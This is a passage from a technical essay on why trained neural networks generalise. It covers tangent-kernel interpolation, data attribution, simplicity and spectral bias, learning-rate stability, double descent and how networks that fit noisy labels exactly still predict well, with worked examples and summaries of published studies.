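This is interpolation in the sense tested here only if the second prediction holds, that nearby examples determine the answer. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points inside a disc of radius 0.5. For several query points, they found the 100 training points most similar under the normalised tangent kernel and the 100 closest by ordinary distance. The two sets were similar but not identical.

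Guo and colleagues made the task harder by enlarging the disc until its edge lay at about 0.89, close to the circle. The 100 points closest to a query by ordinary distance then usually included both classes. The 100 most similar under the kernel were also mixed before training, but by the end most shared the query's label. The same happened with 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, ten per class. Their similarities were mixed across classes before training, but afterwards were high within each class and close to zero between classes.

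Bell and colleagues found an even weaker link with distance in a network trained on three clusters of points. The kernel values were not proportional to distance from the query, and in most directions they grew larger farther from the training data. The kernel xx' behaves the same way.

The labels help to shape the network's gradient space, because training pulls together inputs with the same label. So even if the network interpolates in that space, finding that a query's neighbours share its label explains little about how the network came to classify the query correctly.

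Another of Courtois and colleagues' experiments shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. Each input was a row of 64 positions with exactly two marked, and the network had to determine whether position 32 lay between the marks or on one of them. After training on 1,024 of the 2,016 possible rows, a small network classified all 2,016 correctly. By ordinary distance, a row's nearest neighbours are the 124 others that share one mark with it. They are all equally far away, and about half of them have each label whatever the correct answer is, so copying or averaging their labels would not work. But if we treat each row as a point in a plane, with the positions of its two marks as coordinates, rows that lie close together nearly always have the same label, so interpolating between neighbours would work well.

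### What happens when examples are removed?

A more direct test is to delete examples, train again and see what changes. The terms of the sum alone do not predict the result. Suppose the model f(x) = wx starts at w = 0 and learns from two examples of the rule y = 3x, at x = 1.1 and x = 10. Under gradient flow, its output at x = 1 rises to 3, with 2.96 coming from the example at x = 10 and 0.04 from the one at x = 1.1. If we delete the example at x = 10 and train again, the output is still 3, because the remaining example now corrects the whole error and its term grows from 0.04 to 3. The terms measure how much each example contributed along the path the weights took during training, and deleting an example changes that path.

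Data attribution is the attempt to predict such effects without retraining for every deletion. A common approach is to estimate each training example's effect on a model's output and add up the effects of the examples removed. This linear prediction is sometimes called a datamodel. To test these predictions, researchers remove random subsets, retrain, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

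*MAGIC* (2025) reports correlations near 1 when a small share of the data is removed, such as 1%, while earlier methods often stay below 0.4. Its accuracy declines when 20% is removed. The paper's explanation is that the output changes almost linearly for small changes to the training set but curves as more data is removed, which makes the straight-line estimate worse.

This is good evidence that the effects of individual examples add up, at least for small removals. But *MAGIC* removes examples at random, so the test doesn't show whether the influential ones are close to the query. The model f(x) = wx would pass it too, even though distant points have the largest influence in that model. Testing the second prediction requires comparing the effect of removing close examples with that of removing distant ones. A later section describes influence studies on language models, which give more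 detailed evidence on what the influential examples have in common with the query.

Jeffares and colleagues used their step-by-step sum to ask how many training examples a prediction draws on. With squared error, the approximation turns each prediction into a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ s_i(x) y_i, plus a term from the starting network. They sum the squared weights for each input, average these sums over a set of inputs, and multiply by the number of training examples, n. The resulting measure equals n if a method copies the label of one example for each prediction, and 1 if it gives every label the same weight, 1/n.

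They applied the measure to grokking and double descent, two cases in which test error behaves unexpectedly. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. In both cases, the measure's values for training inputs and new inputs diverged. A network can therefore blend labels one way at its training points and another way elsewhere, and an exact fit does not reveal the difference. The measure does not record where the heavily weighted examples lie, so it cannot distinguish a local average from a blend of distant examples. Changing a label also changes all the weights, because the labels influence how the kernel develops.

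### Sums that fail the four predictions

The exact formulas apply to any model that is differentiable in its parameters. The model w·s(x) from the first section, in which s is a step from 0 to 1, has the kernel s(x)s(x'). Trained on the single example (1, 1) from w = 0, it learns a function with a jump at zero, so a weighted sum over examples does not guarantee modest slopes or small changes in the output. It also does not guarantee that nearby examples count most, because in the model wx distant examples can count more.

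The model f(x) = wx² is a counterexample to the prediction that accuracy is lost away from the data. It is a kernel machine with the fixed kernel x²x'². Trained on the same single example from w = 0, it ends at w = 1 and gives 225 at x = 15, which is correct if the rule is y = x². The model then extrapolates perfectly because its kernel is already quadratic in x, like the rule.

Courtois and colleagues nevertheless see the theorem as a reason to expect failure far from the data. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, to fill in 10,000 outlines of connected shapes. The overlap between its output and the correct one was 99.80% on test shapes but fell to 51% on a much more complicated shape. A simple rule solves the task exactly by going along each row and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every boundary. They conclude that the network had compared the new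 shape with known ones instead of learning this rule.

That may well be what happened, but the sum over examples does not show it, because they also trained a network that did learn the rule. Its architecture was designed for a one-row version of the task. It trained on rows with 10 boundary points, and its error on rows with 20 was about 10⁻⁷. With small changes to the architecture, training no longer found this solution. Gradient descent shaped both networks through their training examples, so the difference between them has to come from the architecture and the solution training found with it.

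The one restriction the sum imposes is that the output at x cannot change during training if the tangent kernel between x and every training example stays at zero. In the one-ReLU network, this happens at x = −1, where the ReLU is off before and after the update, so the output stays at 0 whatever the label at x = 2. At other inputs, the effect of a training example depends on the kernel, which depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the course of training. If trained networks are smooth and local, the explanation must lie in the kernel and the factors that determine it.

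## Why would gradient descent on weights favour smooth functions?

Theorists have proposed three mechanisms that could lead gradient descent to smooth functions. Simple functions may take up more of the space of possible weights, gradient descent may fit gradual variation sooner than rapid variation, and gradient descent with large steps may be unable to settle on a steep fit. The first mechanism, however, favours simple functions, which need not be smooth.

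### Most weight settings give simple functions

Many settings of the weights can give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Consider a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability that the unit outputs 1 for every input is 13/48, and the probability that it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 is 1/48.

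Now suppose the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all have the label 0, and we redraw the weights until the unit fits them. The only functions that fit are "always 0", which also has probability 13/48, and "1 only when both inputs are 1". The unit therefore predicts 0 for (1, 1) in 13 of every 14 successful draws. The weights are never trained, so this preference comes from the weight-to-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights.

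In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the map for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers drew up to 10¹⁰ random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings with repeating patterns. All the frequent functions had low complexity. Extrapolating from the counts, they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

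This agrees with a general bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function f. Because it is an upper bound, complicated functions have to be rare, but a particular simple function can be rare too.

A preference for simplicity also has to be strong enough to offset the number of complex functions, since the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested how strong the preference must be by varying it. They used ten-layer networks with the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, because a wider spread of starting weights weakens the preference in these networks. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and picking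 one uniformly at random gives predictions no better than chance.

With a standard deviation of 1 for the starting weights, as complexity increased, the probability of each function fell about as fast as the number of functions grew, and the networks predicted simple targets well. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions. These networks usually learned functions more complex than the target and predicted simple targets much worse. Both kinds of network predicted very complex targets poorly. An earlier preprint of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), describes a similar loss of accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images when the starting weights were more spread out.

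This is only indirect evidence about smoothness. The seven-input functions are defined only at 128 input combinations, so they have no slopes, and the preprint leaves continuous functions to later research. The closest link to smoothness is a correlation that Valle Pérez and colleagues also found between a function's probability and two measures of how sensitive its output is to input changes.

### Gradual variation comes first

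Spectral bias, the tendency to learn gradual variation before rapid variation, concerns continuous functions directly. It follows from the tangent kernel when that kernel stays fixed. Let r be the list of errors f(x_i) − y_i at the n training points, and let the loss be half the mean squared error, (1/2n) Σ r_i². Gradient flow then gives

dr/dt = −(1/n) K r,

where K is the table of kernel values between the training inputs. Some patterns of error, the eigenvectors of K, keep their shape when K multiplies them and only change in size, by a factor μ called the eigenvalue. An error with such a pattern shrinks as e^(−μt/n), so patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first.

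Suppose two nearby inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other. The eigenvalue is 1.9 for an error that makes both predictions too low by the same amount, and 0.1 for one that makes one prediction too low and the other equally too high. The shared error shrinks at 19 times the rate. If the labels are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0, training first moves both outputs towards 0.5 and separates them much later.

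The same happens with many inputs if the kernel is larger for inputs that are close together. When the error varies gradually, neighbours have errors of the same sign and their corrections add up, whereas the corrections mostly cancel when it varies rapidly. This need not happen with a kernel such as xx', for which the distance between inputs hardly matters.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, demonstrated the effect in deep networks by splitting functions into waves of different frequencies. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that wide, shallow networks learn a wave of frequency k in time proportional to k², so ten times the frequency takes a hundred times as long. The same analysis shows that some smooth functions are an exception. A network with one hidden layer and no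 constants b_i cannot represent waves of odd frequency, including some that vary slowly, however long it trains.

In the kernel regime, the eigenvalues influence which exact fit the network reaches as well as the order in which it learns. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) compares spectral bias to adding a penalty on the learned function. The penalty weights each component in inverse proportion to its eigenvalue, so it falls heavily on rapidly varying components, which have small eigenvalues.

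How rapidly a function varies depends on whether it is measured along the data manifold or across the whole input space. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the manifold has a more complicated shape. Suppose the data lie along a spiral, and each point's label depends on whether it is above or below a horizontal line through the centre. The label flips twice per turn along the spiral, but a single straight line separates the two classes in the plane.

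*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions that were smoother near the examples of each class, with lower frequencies there but higher frequencies overall.

### Large steps cannot settle on sharp minima

The learning rate, η, also limits which minima gradient descent can settle in. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction in weight space is roughly ½λz², where z is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. Each step replaces z with (1 − ηλ)z, so the distance shrinks only if ηλ is less than 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 25, each step turns z into −1.5z, and the weights overshoot further every time. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is at most 2/η in every direction.

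For half the mean squared error, the curvature at an exact fit is easy to calculate. The second derivatives of f drop out because each is multiplied by an error of zero. The curvature along a direction v of length 1 is then (1/n) Σ (∇_w f(x_i) · v)². If v points along the weight gradient of one example, this is at least ‖∇_w f(x_i)‖²/n, so every training example must satisfy

‖∇_w f(x_i)‖² ≤ 2n/η.

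This limits how fast the output changes with the weights. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, linked it to how fast the output changes with the input. The first layer of most networks multiplies the input by a table of weights W, so we can write f(x) = g(Wx). Let s be the gradient of g with respect to Wx. The chain rule gives ∇_W f = s xᵀ and ∇ₓf = Wᵀs. The first of these has size ‖s‖·‖x‖, and the second is at most ‖W‖·‖s‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Therefore

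‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖∇_W f‖ / ‖x‖.

Together, the two results bound the input gradient at each training point by (‖W‖/‖x_i‖)·√(2n/η). A larger learning rate lowers this bound, but the bound is loose. With 1,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1, inputs of length 1 and ‖W‖ = 1, it allows a slope of 141, and it rises with the number of examples. It also doesn't limit the slopes between training points.

Ma and Ying extended the bound a little way beyond the training points. Moving the input from x to x + Δ has the same effect on Wx as adding WΔxᵀ/‖x‖² to W. If the weight gradient at a training point stays moderate for all nearby weights, the input gradient therefore stays moderate for all nearby inputs. They also showed that the random batches of stochastic gradient descent can make the stability condition stricter. Under their assumptions, the error on new data is at most of the order of

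n^(1/k) δ² + εM².

Here all but a fraction ε of new inputs lie within a distance δ of a training example, and M limits the size of the function. A larger k means a stronger form of stability at the minimum and a weaker dependence on n. The bound is useful only when most new inputs lie close to training examples.

Other experiments varied the learning rate and batch size for a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and a convolutional network, VGG-11, trained on CIFAR-10. Solutions with small weight gradients also had small input gradients, and large learning rates and small batches tended to produce both.

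### The same function can be sharp or flat

The curvature of the loss depends on the weights as well as the function. For positive x, the function 1.5x can be written as a·max(0, vx + b) with b = 0 and either a = 1 and v = 1.5, or a = 10 and v = 0.15. If the only example is x = 2 with label 3, the curvature is 14 for the first set of weights and about 500 for the second. A learning rate of 0.1 allows curvature up to 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first set but not the second. A large learning rate excludes a function only if the curvature is too high at all weights that produce that function.

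The spike between x = 0 and x = 1 comes close to meeting this condition. Its graph is flat at both examples, so the slope bound doesn't rule it out. But if we build it from three ReLUs facing right, all three are active at x = 1. Their large contributions cancel there, and a slight change to any one of them upsets the balance. However we rescale the three units, the curvature is at least 28,000, so gradient descent could settle there only with a learning rate below about 0.00007. The flat line through the same points can have a curvature of 1, which allows learning rates up to 2.

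The calculation also reveals a weak spot near the last data point, where even a large kink adds little curvature. A kink's contribution depends on its distance from the examples at which its unit is active, and this distance is small there.

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reviews what has been proved about networks with one hidden layer. In 2021 Mulayoff and colleagues showed that, for one input and an exact fit, a minimum where gradient descent can settle has, roughly speaking, limited total bending. In 2024 Qiao and colleagues removed the need for an exact fit, which matters when the labels contain errors. They proved that the gap between training and test error vanishes as the amount of data grows, and that the error on new inputs shrinks at a nearly optimal rate, n^(−4/5), where n is the number of training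 points. This rate holds only on an interval strictly inside the range of the data, because the learned function can be much rougher near the edge.

With many inputs, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the weak spot becomes a serious problem. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, and a boundary near the edge of the data cuts off a small cap. The number of distinct caps grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so most caps contain very few examples. A unit active on only a few examples can have large weights while adding little to the curvature of the average loss. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering because such units break the data into small pieces.

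They proved that these minima still generalise, but that with d inputs and n training points, the worst-case error can shrink no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Ignoring constants, cutting the error to a tenth then takes 100 times as much data with three inputs and 100,000 times as much with nine. Solutions with small weights avoid this exponential growth in the data needed. In one experiment, gradient descent with a large learning rate reached a mean squared error of about 1.105, and adding weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, reduced it to about 0.055. So for networks with one hidden layer and many inputs, the learning rate is a much weaker source of smoothness than weight decay.

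### Optimiser or architecture?

Gradient descent might merely find one of the functions that random weights would give anyway. To test this, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each set-up and recorded how each one labelled a set of test inputs. They compared how often each labelling appeared with its probability under random weights that fit the training data. The two values agreed well for several architectures, data sets and optimisers. The team concluded that stochastic gradient descent is not the main source of networks' preference for functions that predict well, though changing the optimiser had small, measurable effects.

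In 2022 Chiang and colleagues ran a more direct test without gradients, drawing weights at random until a network fitted the data. Wilson reports in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that this "guess and check" method predicted about as well as ordinary training. He also cites a finding by Geiping and colleagues that large networks perform nearly as well when every training step uses all the data, so the noise from random batches is not essential.

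The comparison by Mingard and colleagues has weaknesses. They estimated the probabilities for random weights with a Gaussian process, which matches a network exactly only when its layers are infinitely wide. They note that Wenzel and colleagues, who approximated networks of ordinary width, found larger differences from standard training. The 2023 preprint adds that Gaussian processes do not learn features, so they cannot account for any accuracy that feature learning contributes.

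Test accuracy also doesn't measure smoothness, because two networks can give every test input the same label and still have very different slopes. The optimiser could therefore have little effect on accuracy and a much larger one on smoothness, and Ma and Ying's experiments suggest that it does affect smoothness. Most of the evidence for crediting the architecture rather than the optimiser concerns accuracy.

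"Architecture" also covers several things here. The spread of the starting weights, which made a large difference in the tanh networks, is a choice about training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that changing it barely affected the preference in ReLU networks, so the activation function matters too. In a review of 16 papers on the forum LessWrong, Quintin describes experiments in which researchers removed the frequency bias of deep networks by changing the activation function. The networks still worked well on some tasks, and on some they improved. Quintin was surprised and wished the researchers had tried it on language models.

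Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved a result for weights drawn at random from all those that fit the data exactly. If the weights have D dimensions and the settings that reproduce the true rule fill D* of them, then

D − D* + 1

examples are enough for the random fit to be exactly right, with probability 1. For example, the model (w₁ + … + w₁₀)x has ten weights, and the settings that give the rule y = 3x fill nine dimensions, so two examples are enough. With a thousand weights, two would still be enough. Extra weights therefore need not require extra data.

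The theorem assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the network can represent the true rule exactly. The network must also be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, which excludes ReLU networks. Under these assumptions, no preference for smoothness is necessary, because the random fit matches a steep rule as exactly as a gentle one. It also matches the rule far from the data, so the fourth prediction fails. But the theorem doesn't explain how a network could predict well from fewer examples than it requires, when many wrong functions still fit.

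Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, developed a way to measure what the training procedure contributes. They treat the final weights as if they minimised the loss plus an unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the gradient of the penalty must cancel the gradient of the loss, so one can choose a form for the penalty and estimate its strength. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 3)² and training stops early at w = 2. The gradient of the loss is −1 there, and the penalty λw² has gradient 4λ, so λ = ¼. Stopping early therefore gives the same weight as minimising the loss plus ¼w².

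The method recovered penalties that the researchers had added and the squared-weight penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. They also used it to estimate a similar effect of dropout, which switches off random units during training. When the network fits its training data exactly, the loss gradient is zero, so the final weights give the method no information about the penalty. A second version uses the individual updates instead. Both versions estimate the effect of a training choice within a given architecture, so they can't measure how much of the preference for smooth functions comes from the architecture itself.

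### A preference that other models share

Wilson argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. In his terms, a model has a soft inductive bias if it can represent almost anything but favours some solutions over others. His main example is a high-degree polynomial Σ w_j x^j with the penalty Σ γ^j w_j², where γ is greater than 1. This penalises higher powers more heavily, so the model uses them only when they are needed to fit the data. In his tests on three problems, a 15th-degree polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well at every sample size as both a quadratic and an ordinary 15th-degree polynomial. Gaussian processes can also fit CIFAR-10 exactly with some labels deliberately wrong, and still predict reasonably well. Wilson considers other features of deep learning, such as representation learning, more distinctive.

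He supports the argument with a bound that is decades old. Before seeing the data, assign each possible function h a probability P(h). For errors measured between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If each function's probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, a function that takes 10,000 bits and fits 50,000 training examples perfectly has an error of at most about 26% on new examples, with 95% confidence. Researchers have used bounds of this type to guarantee an error below 16.6% for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10.

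This partly answers the objection by Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem links accuracy to the simplicity of an individual function. The bound applies to individual functions, but it gives a stronger guarantee for any function that was assigned a high probability in advance, whether simple or complicated. Simple functions get stronger guarantees only because Wilson assigns them higher probabilities, and this choice is useful only if simple functions fit the data.

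### Simple functions that are not smooth

A function is simple if it has a short description, and smooth if its output changes slowly as its input changes. Parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, is simple but not smooth, because changing any single input changes the output. With two inputs, parity means "exactly one input is 1", which the single unit described earlier cannot compute with any weights. A later section considers networks that learn rules of this kind. A gentle curve through a thousand random heights can be very smooth, but it isn't simple, because its description has to include every height.

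The functions that networks learn do not match either idea exactly. Quintin describes an experiment in which a simple linear feature classified most of the training data correctly and a slightly more complicated feature classified all of it. The networks learned the linear feature and memorised the exceptions. The shortest description would presumably have used the more complicated feature, since a list of exceptions is long.

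The two preferences also lead to different predictions away from the data. For the four points from y = x² in the earlier example, both splines predict a value more than 5 too low at x = 4. If the penalty rises steeply enough with the degree, Wilson's polynomial is close to x² and gives about 16. It bends gradually and has a short description, but like other polynomial fits, it is not local.

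## How smooth are trained networks around their training points?

Most theory about smoothness covers networks with one hidden layer or infinite width. For deep networks of ordinary size, researchers have directly measured how steeply the output changes with the input. An exact fit to the training data doesn't show that a network is smooth, because the same networks can also fit random labels.

### Fitting random labels

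According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image data set with random ones and trained popular image networks on the result in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). Training error still fell almost to zero, although the labels had no relation to the images and the networks did badly on new images. With the original labels, the same networks had low error on both the training images and new ones. Their predictions were only slightly worse without weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

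With ten classes, two random labels differ nine times out of ten, however similar the images are. A network that fits random labels therefore has to change its prediction between most neighbouring images, whereas the original labels usually agree for very similar images. The same architecture and training method can produce a fairly gradual function or an erratic one, depending on the labels.

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of fully connected networks that differed only in whether they learned the true CIFAR-10 labels or random ones, and kept the pairs in which both networks fitted their training labels exactly. The networks with random labels had larger input gradients at test images. Gradients were also larger in networks trained without data augmentation, and in networks trained on all the data at every step instead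 of a small batch. In each comparison, the networks with larger gradients also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy.

### Where exact fit begins

Smoothness also depends on how many more weights a network has than it needs to fit its training labels. In double descent, test error rises as networks become large enough to start fitting errors in the labels. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a network can fit every training label, and falls again in larger networks.

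A model with two weights shows why models at the threshold can make large errors. Suppose the correct output is always 1, but the two training points are x = 1 with label 1 and x = 1.1 with the wrong label, 0. The model a + bx has just enough weights to fit both, and its only exact fit is 11 − 10x, which gives −9 at x = 2. Now add a third weight, c, which multiplies a narrow triangle that is 1 high at x = 1.1 and zero at any point more than 0.05 away. Of the many exact fits now possible, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, about a = 0.55, b = 0.45 and c = −1.04, which gives 1.45 at x = 2.

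The larger model is much more accurate at x = 2, but it has a spike at x = 1.1 with a slope of about 21, twice as steep as the line it replaced. Test error can therefore fall beyond the threshold either because the network becomes smoother everywhere, or because it follows the correct rule almost everywhere and confines the effect of each wrong label to a spike.

### Slopes at the training points

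In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) tested which of these happens in deep networks. For each training image, they calculated how fast the loss changes as the pixels change. They also estimated how fast this slope changes by comparing it before and after slightly changing the image's colours. They call the loss sharp where these numbers are large.

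To study the network further from each training image, Gamba and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes each colour channel as a sum of simple patterns of decreasing strength. Removing more of the weakest patterns moves the image further from the original, so joining the altered images in order gives a path away from the training point. They averaged the loss, accuracy, slope and curvature along several such paths per image.

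Their main experiment used networks with four convolutional layers, which had w, 2w, 4w and 8w channels, for every w from 1 to 64. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels corrupted, making 4,000 passes through the data at a nearly constant learning rate. They used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics from each batch), so the architecture and the optimiser were the only sources of smoothness.

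The networks began to fit the training data exactly at about w = 15. Sharpness peaked there, even at the training points, and fell rapidly in larger networks. The peaks were much higher around mislabelled images than around correctly labelled ones, but in the largest networks the loss was nearly flat around both. These networks confidently predicted the wrong label for a mislabelled image and for the altered versions of it along the paths, so the error was not confined to a narrow spike.

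The same rise and fall appeared on CIFAR-100 without added label errors. It also appeared in ResNet-18s trained with the Adam optimiser and data augmentation, although accuracy dropped and slopes increased on the longest paths. (The paper's main text says these networks had batch normalisation, but its appendix says they had none.) In transformers trained to translate, the input gradient of the loss at training points also rose and then fell as the models grew.

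The loss can be nearly flat even where the network's scores change steeply. Suppose a two-class network's score for the correct class exceeds its score for the other by s. The usual classification loss is then ln(1 + e^(−s)), and the size of its slope is that of s divided by 1 + e^s. If s = 10 and changes at a rate of 1,000, the loss changes at a rate of only 0.045. Large networks trained for thousands of passes tend to be very confident, so some of the flattening may come from confidence rather than from scores that change more slowly. Accuracy along the paths doesn't depend on confidence, and it also increased with network size.

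The paths also stay close to the original image, and their directions were not chosen to change the network's answer. The experiment is good evidence that typical slopes near training points are modest, but it doesn't test the directions in which the output changes fastest or most of the space between examples.

### Flat near the examples, steep between classes

Novak and colleagues examined part of that space by drawing ellipses through three MNIST training digits. Most points on such an ellipse are blends of digits. The network's sensitivity, measured by the input gradients of its class probabilities, dropped sharply near each training digit and rose in between. It rose more when the three digits belonged to different classes. Sensitivity was uniform along random ellipses, which pass nowhere near real digits.

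A network's output has to change somewhere between two classes, and a smooth interpolator would spread that change out. Suppose the probability of "cat" falls from almost 1 to almost 0 between two images a distance of 10 apart, an average fall of about 0.1 per unit of distance. If the cat score minus the dog score falls evenly from 10 to −10, the softmax turns this straight line into two plateaus with a drop between them, and halfway between the images the probability falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit. Part of the pattern that Novak and colleagues found could therefore arise even if the scores changed evenly.

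They also counted kinks by recording which hidden units switched on or off along each ellipse. They found fewer kinks near the training digits too, and the softmax cannot explain this because it acts only on the final scores.

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked the kinks during training. To measure how many lay near an example, they placed a small frame of points around it and counted the units that were on at some of the points and off at others. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the number of kinks near the examples fell, rose, and then fell again from about step 10,000. In this final phase, kinks gathered around the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to another.

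The shift came long after the network had fitted its training data, at about the time it began to resist adversarial examples. Humayun and colleagues saw similar changes in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and in a small transformer trained on Shakespeare. They did not find the late improvement with batch normalisation, which many image networks use.

Their count weights large and slight kinks equally, so it doesn't measure slope, but it fits the pattern on the ellipses. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) adds that networks whose number of linear pieces drops in this way tend to be nearly piecewise constant. It also describes how these pieces move during training as an open theoretical problem, even for shallow networks.

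Late in training, a classifier can become flatter around its examples and steeper at the boundaries between classes. This agrees with the prediction that slopes are modest near the training points, but less well with the idea that the network's output changes gradually between them.

### Spikes or wide areas around wrong labels?

The rival picture, a simple function plus narrow spikes, comes from efforts to explain how a model can fit wrong labels exactly and still predict well. One such model predicts the label at x by averaging the training labels, weighting each example x_i by 1/‖x − x_i‖^d, where d is the input dimension. At a training point, that point's label has infinite weight, so the fit is exact. A short distance away, the combined weight of the other examples can exceed that of a wrong label. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) that some weighted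 nearest-neighbour rules of this general kind approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows, even when some labels are wrong.

A simple calculation shows how the two pictures differ in practice. Suppose there are two well-separated classes, and somebody flips each label with probability 10%, in the training data and in the test data. A function with negligible spikes gives the correct class almost everywhere, so it disagrees with a test label only when that label is wrong, which is 10% of the time. Copying the nearest training label gives the wrong class 10% of the time. The copied label disagrees with the test label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which has probability

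0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

So the spiky function has an error of 10% on noisy test labels and 0% on clean ones. The copying rule has an error of 18% on noisy labels and 10% on clean ones.

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their test error as the number of training examples grows without limit.

| Type of overfitting | Test error with unlimited data | Exact-fit methods of this type |
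|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best possible | The weighted average above |
| Tempered | Worse than the best possible but better than guessing | One nearest neighbour; linear spline |
| Catastrophic | No better than guessing, or unlimited if the outputs are numbers | A polynomial with as many coefficients as data points |

They trained a large residual network to separate the animals from the vehicles in CIFAR-10, with various proportions of the training labels flipped. When the network fitted the labels exactly, its overfitting was tempered. Across the classification experiments, the error on clean test images settled close to the proportion of flipped labels as the training set grew, rather than approaching zero. With 10% of labels flipped, the clean error is about 10%, so these networks belong with the 18% case.

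This rules out spikes of negligible size, and it agrees with Gamba and colleagues' finding that large networks predict wrong labels over an area around each mislabelled image. It doesn't mean that the networks copy the label of the image with the most similar pixels, because the error would be the same if each training label, right or wrong, determined the answer for an equal share of new images, however the networks measure closeness.

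The same networks did much better if training stopped before they had fitted the wrong labels. When the task was to tell 0s from 1s in photographs of house numbers, networks stopped early approached zero error on clean images, even with many training labels flipped. When networks were trained until they fitted every label, the error again settled at a level that rose with the proportion of flipped labels. None of these data sets was large by current standards, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether some tasks would produce benign or catastrophic results.

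### Why smooth exact fits spread errors

A linear spline that fits its training points exactly spreads the errors in their labels across the gaps between them. If the errors at the two ends of a gap are independent, with variance σ², then the spline's error a fraction t of the way across is a weighted average of the two, with mean square [(1 − t)² + t²]σ². Averaged over the gap, this is two-thirds of σ². Adding examples shortens the gaps but leaves this average unchanged, because the new labels contain errors too.

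A stronger preference for smoothness can make this worse. Mallinar and colleagues studied kernel machines whose eigenvalues fall as i^(−α), where i is the eigenvalue's rank. Larger values of α penalise rapidly varying components more heavily. With an exact fit and unlimited data, the average squared error on new noisy labels approaches ασ², while the best possible is σ². For the tangent kernel of a very wide ReLU network, α is about 1 + 1/d, so the excess shrinks as the number of inputs d grows. The Gaussian kernel penalises rapid variation so heavily that its eigenvalues fall faster than any power, and its error grows without limit. (The derivation relies on approximations that the authors call non-rigorous, but their experiments agreed with it.)

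Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, proved a related result for regression with a fixed number of input dimensions. Under their assumptions, a function that fits noisy labels too closely can approach the best possible error only if its derivatives become very large. If the derivatives are moderate, a wrong label pulls the function away from the truth over a volume of about 1/n, where n is the number of examples. A fixed share of the examples has this effect, so the affected volumes add up to a fixed share of the space, however large n is. The result covers infinitely wide ReLU networks in the kernel regime.

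Haas and colleagues then built a network that does produce spikes. They trained ordinary two-layer ReLU networks on 15 noisy points around a circle and found that the fit was too smooth to predict well. Replacing each ReLU with

max(0, z) + 0.014·sin(100z + π/4)

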